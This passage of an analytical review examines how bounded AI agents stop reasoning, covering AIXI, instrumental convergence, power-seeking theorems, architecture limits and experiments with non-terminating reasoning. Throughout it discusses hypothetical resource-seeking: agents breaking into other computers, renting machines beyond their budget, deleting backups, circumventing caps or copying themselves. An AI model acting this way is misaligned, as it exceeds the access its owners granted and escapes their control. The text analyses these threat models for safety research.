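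Thorstad considers two philosophical explanations and rejects both. The first, which he calls indirection, says that an action is rational if it results from rational deliberation. Some economists have extended this idea to the entire series of problems. They prove that, under certain conditions, the problems converge on a limit whose solution settles all the problems below it. Thorstad doubts that such limits have much to do with the problems bounded agents face, but his main objection is that indirection can't distinguish a rational policy from the bad reasoning and actions it sometimes produces. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their general policy of trusting quick answers may be rational, since checking every answer would take too much effort.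 But their reasoning in this case was still bad, and a bet on their answer would be bad too. Indirection would have to count the policy, the reasoning and the bet as rational.

The other explanation, weakening, lowers the standard so that a good enough action counts as rational. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad answers with Michael Slote's case of a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price though she could get more with no extra delay or risk. It is hard to see why turning down the extra money is rational. Weakening doesn't end the regress either, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it, and an order in which to examine options, and she can deliberate about each.

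Thorstad's own solution is to keep the levels separate. He judges each action, each way of deliberating, and each way of choosing how to deliberate by whether it is the best available at its own level. For instance, the time and effort spent thinking count against a method of choosing a hotel, but not against the hotel. An agent probably faces only the first few levels of problems, because it cannot act on the rest. Even if it did face a twelfth-level problem, the best response would be to do nothing. It therefore does not need to solve all the levels together before acting. Thorstad notes that people seem to handle the second level largely through feelings about how their thinking is going, which take much less effort than forming a theory of their own deliberation.

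That settles how to assess a bounded agent, but an engineer still has to build one that stops. Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, scores a program π by *V*(π) = *U*(π) − *C*(π), its performance at the task minus the cost of running it. He assesses this from outside, so the program does not have to calculate its own score, and one that never considers whether to think further may score highest. The regress can reappear for the designer, because finding the best program is often as hard as the task itself, as Icard acknowledges. In practice, designers settle for a program they can find before their own time and money run out.

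### Utility or ethical values?

An agent that follows the value of computation consults a utility at every step. A satisficer does too, but its utility is cruder. Simon wrote his threshold as a pay-off of 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for the rest. The mail sorter and a run that halts at a hard cap consult no utility, but in both cases someone outside the machine has decided how much time an answer is worth. Reasoning can end without involving anyone's utility, as it does in a power cut, but a utility explains how it can end at a sensible point other than by luck.

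Defenders of values can claim this as a concession, since the sceptic has only moved the values from the machine to the people who configure it. The figure of 2 a minute reflects what else the time and money could have done, and ranking those alternatives is a judgement about what matters. Doyle notes that an artificial agent's preferences may differ from the utilities the system has for its user, its designer and bystanders. Someone has to decide whose interests to count, and leaving bystanders out is an ethical decision even if the engineer never thinks of it as one. Icard allows that a utility can measure how good an outcome is in absolute terms, moral considerations included.

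A sceptic can reply that the concession covers only utility. Icard also allows a utility that an engineer stipulates to make a machine perform a task, and the machine need not share it in any meaningful sense. The arithmetic is the same whatever the units stand for. A program that plans a fraud, and that gains 10, 5 and 2.5 from successive minutes of thinking but loses 2 for each minute, should also stop after three minutes.

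The sceptic has the stronger argument about the length of reasoning. Ethical values may help explain where the penalty on thinking time comes from, but any penalty will produce a stopping point if the expected gains from further thinking eventually fall below it. However, stopping at that point doesn't ensure an ethical result. In the fraud example, the program stops at the point that is best for its utility and produces a plan for a fraud.

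## Whether conclusions about ideal agents carry over to built systems

The firm's agent rented 200 machines because one test required them. Some theorists argue that a capable enough agent would have reason to keep acquiring machines for as long as it could, whatever its task. They first made this argument about ideal agents, and sceptics object that nobody can build such an agent.

### AIXI

An ideal agent needs a probability for every outcome, and decision theory doesn't say where the probabilities come from. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled this gap with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that can start out knowing nothing about its surroundings. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the environment. At each step it drops the programs that don't reproduce what it has observed so far. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>,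 where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 13-bit program counts an eighth as much as a 10-bit one. AIXI then compares policies, which are rules that give an action for every possible history. The value of a policy π is

*V*(π) = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> *R*(*q*, π),

where *R*(*q*, π) is the total reward the agent would collect over its lifetime if *q* were the true environment. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

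No computer can run this calculation. The sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing an observation, and no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. A computer could run that one in principle, but even a length limit of 100 bits would leave about 10<sup>30</sup> programs to consider. A much rougher approximation has learned to play a simple form of Pac-Man.

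AIXI's lifetime can be a fixed number of steps, but the computing it does at each step has no limit. AIXI is also separate from the world it reasons about. It sends actions to that world and receives observations from it, but its definition doesn't include the hardware that does the reasoning.

### Why almost any goal might call for more computing

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. Better algorithms and faster hardware would improve its chess, so it has a reason to obtain both. If it learns that other people's computers could run its search, it has a reason to break into them, because its goal of playing good chess gives it no reason not to.

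In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this general form of the idea instrumental convergence.

1. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. More resources, including computing, help with almost any goal.
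3. The agent can never be certain that it has achieved its goal, so there is always something left to gain.
4. Further resources cost the agent less than they bring.
5. Nothing in the goal rules out the means of getting them.
6. So the agent keeps acquiring resources without limit.

The third step is the least obvious, and Bostrom defends it with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops, and it may gather more resources to check with.

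Suppose success is worth $10,000 to this agent, and after the first count it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it made a mistake. All further checking is then worth at most $10 in total. Even a small price per check would stop the agent, as in the search for a better server arrangement, so it checks endlessly only if each check is free.

Bostrom himself allows that agents without easy ways to get resources may not find them worth the effort, and that competition from equally powerful agents complicates his conclusion. More thinking power isn't always worth having either. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's conclusion that an agent would seek resources without limit concerns one with advanced technology and no serious rivals, which needs less and less effort to get more.

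### The machine that had to settle the Riemann hypothesis

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined giving such an agent a problem in pure mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The agent converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to work on the problem.

In a commentary for the think tank IEET, John Danaher sets out Bostrom's two replies to the obvious remedy of giving the machine a goal it can finish. If the goal is to make a million paperclips, the agent still can't be certain that it has made them, so it continues. If the goal is to be 95% sure of success, the agent may get there by a route that no human would have expected. Unlike the first reply, the second gives the agent no reason to keep going, so the remaining worry is about scope, or which means the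 agent will use. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of these possibilities, since what looks outlandish now might or might not be likely for a very advanced system.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the result as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Alpöge and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

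So a finite amount of work was enough, which nobody could have guaranteed beforehand. A program that goes through all possible proofs and disproofs in order stops only if one exists. If the hypothesis had been true but unprovable, that program would have run forever. Blind search would have been hopeless in any case, because there are about 10<sup>301</sup> different texts 1,000 bits long, and this proof is vastly longer. Alpöge chose the general direction, and Claude proposed and developed arguments within it. Sceptics can fairly count this as evidence for their view, because Claude used learned habits of search, with a person steering, to reach an extremely hard result without anything like AIXI's procedure.

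But the machine in the thought experiment builds more computers because they would raise its chance of success, or its confidence afterwards, whether or not the proof needs a solar system's worth of them. Some doubt remained in the real case too. Understanding AI points out that the proof could still be wrong if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. To reduce that doubt, people checked the proof with several independently written programs, and Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the verification. These checks serve the same purpose as the paperclip maker's extra counts. Mathematicians accepted the result after a handful of them, but an agent with free computing and no other use for it would still be checking.

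The real project also lacked most of the conditions the argument assumes. A person directed it and decided when to announce the result, and the published accounts don't describe Claude choosing or buying its own hardware. The proof therefore refutes the claim that any system able to settle the hypothesis would inevitably seize resources along the way. It is weak evidence about how an equally able system would behave if it had its own goal, no supervisor and money to spend.

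### Objections from what can be built

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, challenged the idea that a system could keep making itself more intelligent. He started from an equation of Bostrom's, in which intelligence *I* grows at the rate

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*,

where *O* is the effort going into improvement and *R* is the system's resistance to being improved. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises too, because the easy improvements come first, growth levels off to a steady pace. For example, if each unit of intelligence adds 2 to effort and 1 to resistance, the rate approaches 2 units per unit of time and never exceeds it.

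Benthall then asked what limits a system's ability to predict, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He modelled the system as starting with prior probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It can calculate the updates more accurately until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its priors, since by definition they contain whatever it didn't learn from data. Only getting more informative data can improve its predictions without a fixed limit, and that data has to come from the world.

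These ceilings may be a long way off, since a program that relies on crude approximations could improve a great deal before reaching the limit of perfect updating. The larger problem is that the argument doesn't rule out resource-seeking. Benthall concludes that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data. Omohundro's robot tries to acquire other people's computers for the same reason. If an agent soon exhausts what it can gain by rewriting its own code, it has even more reason to seek outside resources. This fits Benthall's suggestion that regulators who control hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

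A different objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that an agent can tractably work out choices that satisfy the axioms of rational choice for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of these other functions must either maximise its utility only approximately or keep its choices consistent with the axioms and give up on coming close to what it originally wanted.

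One of their examples shows that an ordinary preference can be hard to evaluate. Suppose someone prefers road networks on which a salesman can visit every city for less than a certain cost. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> round trips, and a computer testing a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. With 30 cities it would need about 10<sup>14</sup> years. If many utilities are like this, no machine could feasibly be a perfect maximiser unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

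Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many deployed systems, such as agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, only roughly approximate maximisers, so theorems about maximisers don't fully describe them. Rewarding a network for good actions doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward in situations it never met in training. Calling the network a maximiser may also convey very little information, because almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function.

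### What a bounded agent still has to gain

The post *10 quick takes about AGI* answers the complexity objection by noting that complexity results concern methods guaranteed to solve every instance of a problem as it grows. A particular instance may have regularities that make it easy, and an approximate answer may be enough. Programs that exploit the structure of particular maps have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but programmers can often see at a glance that a program will stop. When a commenter pressed the objection, the post's author asked why it would matter if an agent maximised imperfectly.

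An agent doesn't seem to need perfect reasoning to be dangerous. Chess programs don't play perfectly, since nobody has solved chess, but they beat every human player. Likewise, an agent that outwits people only needs to be better than they are, and perfection adds little. One commenter's stronger objection is that plans involving many people go wrong in unpredictable ways, and a single suspicious person might be enough to stop one. Extra computing won't remove that uncertainty, which makes any particular scheme less likely to succeed, though an agent that can try repeatedly doesn't need its first scheme to work.

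The argument about computing applies better to bounded agents than to ideal ones. AIXI already does unlimited computing at every step, so a faster machine would not improve its decisions, but an agent with limited computing can get better results by doing more of it.

In the search for a better server arrangement, a one-minute cap lowered the agent's utility by 3.5 units, so it should give up at most that much to get the cap raised. If the cap were three minutes or more, the agent would gain nothing from raising it, because it would stop at three minutes anyway. But if delay didn't count in its utility, it would gain something by raising any cap. A hard cap therefore gives an agent that doesn't count delay a standing reason to get around the cap, and including delay in the utility can remove that reason.

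To act on a reason to change the cap, an agent must also represent the cap as something it could change and have some means of changing it. Most software doesn't meet these conditions. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, ordinary tools have no preference about the conditions under which they stop, because they can't represent the environment they run in. Language-model agents are a less clear case. Anthropic's task budgets show the model how many tokens it has left, and an agent with access to a cloud account can start a second copy of itself on another machine. Finding out whether agents do such things in practice requires records from deployed systems.

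### Power-seeking without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a weaker one. Its simplest example is a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser dies under the two assignments that give death the 10 and survives under the other four, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

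The proof applies to any decision procedure, maximiser or not, with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, that can be *retargeted*. If *A* is the smaller set of outcomes and *B* the larger, this means that every setting that makes the procedure favour *A* can be rearranged in *n* different ways to make it favour *B*, without ever producing the same rearranged setting twice. Counting then shows that, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many make the procedure favour *B* as make it favour *A*. Some procedures that learn by trial and error meet this condition, but a procedure that always picks the same outcome does not.

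Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be easier to retarget. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one early algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not make it go anywhere else. Suppose a better explorer can reach both a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that capable agents in the real world will also be retargetable, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power.

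This removes perfect rationality from the argument, but "power-seeking" can mean very little here. Even a procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random counts as power-seeking, because it survives two times out of three. The theorem is about how many settings favour the larger set of outcomes, and developers don't choose settings at random. The firm chose "cut the cloud bill" for a reason and could have chosen a reward that penalised renting machines. Turner and Tadepalli say that they haven't proved anyone will build such agents, and that their results are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or can't be retargeted.

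Philosophers dispute how strongly even maximisers tend to seek survival and resources. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that one shouldn't give better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival or gain it resources. It does find some weaker biases in such an agent's choices. One reply is that the paper's models leave out the actions at issue, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Counting desires can't settle which choices to model, which is part of the disagreement.

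Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a milder claim in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He doubts that training must lead to power-seeking, partly because the usual argument assumes a model that pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data. But he thinks models will develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. This claim doesn't depend on an ideal agent, but it includes no estimate of how often destructive behaviour would arise. If one strange behaviour in a hundred persists, and one in a hundred of those is destructive, then one in 10,000 is dangerous, which would add up to many cases across millions of runs. If each fraction is one in a million, the danger is negligible. Measurements of how coherent real models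 are would narrow the range. Amodei may also give the usual argument too little credit, since a utility function can weigh hundreds of concerns, and extra resources would help with most of them.

### Which premises need an ideal agent

The steps of the resource-seeking argument fare differently once the agent is a built system.

| Premise | Does it need an ideal agent? | What holds for built systems |
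|---|---|---|
| The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility | Yes | Some agents act on some of the gains they find |
| More computing helps with almost any goal | No, and an ideal agent would gain nothing from it | True wherever more thinking improves results |
| There is always something left to gain | Yes, since the agent must act on minute doubts | False for a system that stops at "good enough" |
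| Further resources cost the agent less than they bring | No, this depends on prices and on who pays | Often true of modest amounts on someone else's account |
| Nothing in the goal rules out the means | No | True whenever the designer left the prohibition out |

The "unlimited" part of the conclusion holds only if the idealised premises are true and resources are nearly free. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the firm's agent to try to convert the solar system. But an agent with a limited budget can still have good reason to use more than its owner meant to give it, such as an extra 200 machines, and may do so if it notices the opportunity and nothing rules it out.

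### Bounds as something to build

Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Bullock treat boundedness as a goal for engineers, whereas sceptics usually treat it as a fact about machines. They assume that the world will neither slow AI down nor solve the problem of making arbitrarily powerful systems safe. They therefore propose building what they call Bounded AI, meaning systems capable enough in some domain to bring large benefits but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. Their existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

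A designer would have to specify limits on the system's effects inside and outside its domain, and say how operators could interrupt each kind before it did serious harm. For the cloud agent, the domain is the firm's account. The designer might limit effects outside the account by blocking all network access except to the provider, and effects inside it by capping daily spending and making sure halting the agent also shuts down every machine it started. Deleting the backups would need its own limit, because it happens inside the domain and is over before anyone can interrupt it. These limits apply to the whole system, since a scaffold can give a model abilities it lacks alone.

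Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different way to keep a general assistant within bounds. An assistant whose utility is the sum of its rewards across all the tasks it might receive has a reason to steer its user towards easy ones. They propose that it instead rank outcomes only when they involve the same tasks at the same times, and have no preference between different schedules of tasks. It would then work hard at each task without trying to influence which tasks came next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

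The case for Bounded AI rests heavily on the possibility that a system can be very capable at some tasks and poor at others. Bagiński and Bullock, writing in early 2025, cited a model that answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. Models have improved a great deal since, and such gaps may close, although Understanding AI still considers it possible that systems able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will struggle to plan a wedding. The proposal is weakest in the areas with the highest stakes, such as medicine and the software that runs life-critical equipment, because the skills that do good there are hard to separate from those that could do great damage. It rules out using such a system to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand that field well enough to set the limits. Its definition of Bounded AI also depends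 on what counts as "unacceptable damage", which it leaves to human judgement.

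## What formal results say about the limits set by architecture

Bagiński and Bullock want engineers to build limits into AI systems. A language model's architecture already sets some limits, and computer scientists have proved theorems about them. The results depend on whether the model answers immediately, writes out its reasoning first, or runs in a loop with memory outside its context window.

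### Answering in a single pass

The transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to each token's position, and the layer then transforms the result. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers, so it does 32 rounds of processing before each new token, however difficult that token is to work out. A longer input increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds.

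Theorists describe this limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that combine bits. A problem is in the class TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Some of the gates may take a majority vote of their inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>.

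This limit probably excludes some simple tasks. In a shell game with five cups, the player follows a ball through a series of swaps. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads, needs only five states to do this. But the game is one of the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, though nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. If they are right, no transformer can follow the ball through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

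### Writing out the steps

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much such writing adds. Their result compares transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed set of rules and read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. For an input of length *n* and *t*(*n*) written steps,

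TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in about *t*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, some transformer can solve it by writing *t*(*n*) tokens before it answers. No transformer can solve a problem this way if a Turing machine would need more than about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of tape to solve it.

In the proof of the first half, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. Attention then retrieves what the machine last wrote at its current tape position. The second half holds because a Turing machine simulating the transformer has to store little more than the tokens written so far.

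| Steps written | Steps for an input of 1,000 symbols | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | About 10 | Only problems in L, those solvable with working memory that grows as log *n* |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and nothing that needs memory growing faster than *n* |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*<sup>2</sup> | Exactly P, the problems solvable in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* |

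The transformers in these proofs are somewhat idealised. For example, their numerical precision increases slowly as the text gets longer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, who found that written steps also add computational power at finite precision. More importantly, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The number of steps can also be impractical. With an input of 10,000 tokens, *n*<sup>2</sup> steps would be 100 million tokens, a hundred times the largest context window in most current Claude models.

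A model with a cap on steps can't solve problems that need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. This limits how difficult a problem the model can solve, but it doesn't rule out short plans, such as deleting backups.

### Counting the states

These theorems apply when the text can grow as long as necessary, but real context windows are finite. A deterministic model always continues the same text in the same way. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton whose state is the contents of the window.

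Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the window holds a million, and the software drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. A full window can then hold

(10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000,000</sup>

different texts. Each window determines the next, so a system that keeps running must eventually return to a window it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. With two tokens and a window of three, there are only eight possible windows, so the repeat comes within eight steps.

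The bound has no practical effect on a real model. At 65 tokens a second, a model running since the Big Bang would have written about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> tokens, while the number of possible windows has five million digits. Even in principle, the bound doesn't limit the length of the output, because a system can repeat itself forever. It doesn't apply if the software picks tokens at random, since the same window can then lead to different continuations.

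The rule that generation stops when the window is full is much more useful. At that speed, a model fills a million-token window in about four and a quarter hours. Even a model that keeps repeating one sentence will stop then.

### Adding memory outside the window

Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, sent it to the model, stored its output, and fetched the next prompt. With suitable prompts, the model carried out the rules of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program a computer can run.

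This machine has 15 states and two symbols, so Schuurmans had 29 different cases to check. The model got every one right. Because a run of any length is correct if each step is, he concluded that the combined system could carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. The model needed no further training, but its behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

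*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) addresses the possible objection that the program around the model did part of the computing. It removes most of that outside computing by using the text itself as memory. The model reads from the front of a long text and adds its output to the end, so it later reads back what it wrote. The paper reduces a universal machine to 2,027 rules, all of which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied correctly. Software still has to move the model's context window along the text, and the text must be able to grow without limit.

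No real memory is unlimited, but a one-terabyte disk has about 10<sup>2,400,000,000,000</sup> possible states, so an agent with a disk will not run out of new ones. A model in such a loop can run any program, and the halting problem has no general solution, so there is no general test for whether a given run will end. Guaranteeing that it ends requires a hard cap on its length or restricting the agent to tasks that are known to finish.

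Universality is also a weak property in that a system can have it without raising any concern about what it might decide to do. Computers from the 1950s, for example, would be universal with enough tape.

### What gets lost when scaffolds stretch the window

Scaffolds provide outside memory in practice. Besides compacting the record, they store notes for the model to look up later, and they hand parts of a task to other model calls, each with its own context window. A recursive language model, a 2025 design, holds the long text as a variable in a program and edits it by writing code. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) mentions this design alongside PRO-LONG, a 2026 system that keeps a complete log and searches it with code.

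Their own scaffold, built at Meta, separates workers, which do the task, from a controller, which decides what to do next. The scaffold stores everything the workers produce. The controller carries only a compact account of the run from one decision to the next, but it can retrieve the stored work. They tested the scaffold on ProgramBench, where an agent has to reconstruct a program, with an allowance of 1,200 model calls. With GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of tests on average. A similar agent that made each decision in a single call containing the accumulated history passed 63.7%. So an agent can work well without keeping its whole history in context. If the allowance runs out before the agent finishes, the scaffold guarantees that the run ends by making the agent submit an answer it already has.

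Summaries lose information. There are about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible 10,000-token summaries, so on average each would have to represent 10<sup>4,950,000</sup> different million-token records. Ordinary records are repetitive, and a good summary can keep most of what matters. But the model has to predict what will matter before the requirements of the rest of the task are clear, which is a version of the frame problem. Keeping the originals helps only if the model detects when it needs to look something up. Dahal and colleagues warn that a wrong judgement about earlier work can lead a model to continue a failed approach or discard a correct answer.

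Sceptics can reasonably take this as evidence that agents get worse over long runs, not more powerful. But forgetting doesn't reliably make an agent safer. Suppose the cloud agent reads at 11 p.m. that one backup holds the only copy of the firm's invoices, but by 3 a.m. its summary includes only the backups' cost of $900 a month. Deletion now looks more acceptable because the agent has lost the fact that counted against it.

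### How many steps a model can track

Models also lose track of things that are still in the context window. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this mainly with puzzles in which a model rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours. For example, turning CAB into ABC takes two swaps, first to ACB and then to ABC. The hardest puzzles needed 60 swaps, and an answer counted only if it produced exactly the right order.

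GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. The "deterministic horizon" is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%. Across twelve models, it ranged from 19 steps for the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a risk of error that rises at each step. For GPT-4o, the risk at step *i* is 0.02 + 0.001*i*, so the chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is at most about

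exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2).

The formula gives 50% reliability at 22 steps. If the risk of error had stayed at 2% a step, the model would have reached about 35 steps at the same reliability. For 95% reliability, the formula allows only about two steps. These numbers come from a fit to the overall accuracy curve, and the risk at each step was not measured directly.

The researchers attribute the horizon to architecture, because attention spreads more thinly as the reasoning gets longer. Some of their evidence supports this. Encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length raised it by 0.9 points. Cutting another model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 made almost no difference, so the window's size was not the problem.

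The case for a fixed ceiling is weaker. The training experiment used one small model, and *The Deterministic Horizon* estimates that the measured spreading of attention explains only about 11% of the growth in errors. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also implies that some transformer could track a fixed number of items through any number of swaps by writing down each swap. Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, puts the horizon of Qwen-2.5-7B at 25 to 27 steps on arithmetic, proofs and navigation, compared with 19 on the swapping puzzles. If architecture alone set the horizon, it would be the same on all of these tasks.

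The thesis also defines "effective lookahead" as the number of moves ahead for which an agent evaluates every possibility correctly. Guo uses it to design auctions for AI agents and sets it at two moves for current models, without deriving that number from data. Using a collection of strategic games, Guo measured how often four older models departed from the best strategy when two moves of lookahead were enough to find it. The rates ranged from about 13% for Claude 3 Opus to 22% for Mixtral-8x22B.

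In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how far ahead models look when playing four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves each model had considered. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred this from their moves rather than from written reasoning.

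Models also made little use of the deeper lines they wrote. Chen and colleagues compared two methods of predicting a model's move from its tree. One used the whole tree, and the other used only the position immediately after each candidate move. When the two predictions differed, the one-move method was right on 1,236 turns and the whole-tree method on 512.

Short lookahead makes elaborate schemes less likely, which partly supports the sceptic. It does not protect against one-step harmful plans, and may even make them more likely when the benefit is immediate and the harm is delayed. Deleting backups, for example, saves money at once but causes harm months later. Tools also overcome much of the limitation. When Guo and colleagues let models call an exact solver, accuracy on the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%.

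### From a bare model to an agent

The architecture of a bare model limits how long it can reason, provided the software stops when the context window is full. It also limits the resources the model can use, because each token takes a bounded amount of computation and a model that can only write text can't rent a server. It limits the scope of reasoning only by putting some difficult problems out of reach.

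In an agent, the limit on length disappears once the scaffold starts compacting the record, and the limit on resources disappears once the agent gets an account it can spend from. Limited lookahead and errors in long calculations remain, but the agent can use tools for exact work and correct its plans as results come in. The cloud agent's run therefore ends when the model stops calling tools or the run reaches the two-million-token cap. The architecture does not rule out the 200 machines or the deletion of the backups.

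## Experiments that vary how long models reason

If models reliably stopped reasoning at a sensible point, the cloud agent's token cap would hardly matter. Researchers have tested whether they do by letting models reason freely, cutting them off early and pushing them to continue. Some of these experiments also record how a model's conclusions change as it reasons for longer, which is evidence about whether more reasoning makes real systems more like the ideal agent.

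### Models that never finish

A reasoning model writes a marker when it has finished thinking, and the text after the marker is its answer. Nothing in the architecture makes it write the marker. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) compares Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, with its competitors. Two small competitors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, failed to write the marker on "a non-trivial fraction of prompts" and kept reasoning indefinitely. The report doesn't give the exact fraction. Without a cap these models scored close to zero, so the JetBrains engineers set the software to end the thinking after 32,000 tokens, a limit they call generous but arbitrary.

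Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. Kojic and colleagues suspect that the small ones had too little reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on text they had written themselves. The test conditions may also have made the problem worse, because the software nearly always picked the most probable next token, and a model that starts repeating itself is unlikely to stop repeating without some randomness.

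Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) do give rates for another small model in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. They gave it 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, and stopped each run at 10,000 tokens.

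| Outcome | Share of runs | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished thinking | 56.5% | 96.5% | about 4,100 |
| Still thinking at the ceiling | 43.5% | 11.5% | 10,000 |

By these averages, about 65% of all tokens went into runs that never finished. Runs on hard problems were less likely to finish, but a problem's position in the exam, where later problems are harder, explained less than a fifth of the variation. Among the hardest third of the problems, all 18 runs that finished were correct and all 41 that didn't were wrong.

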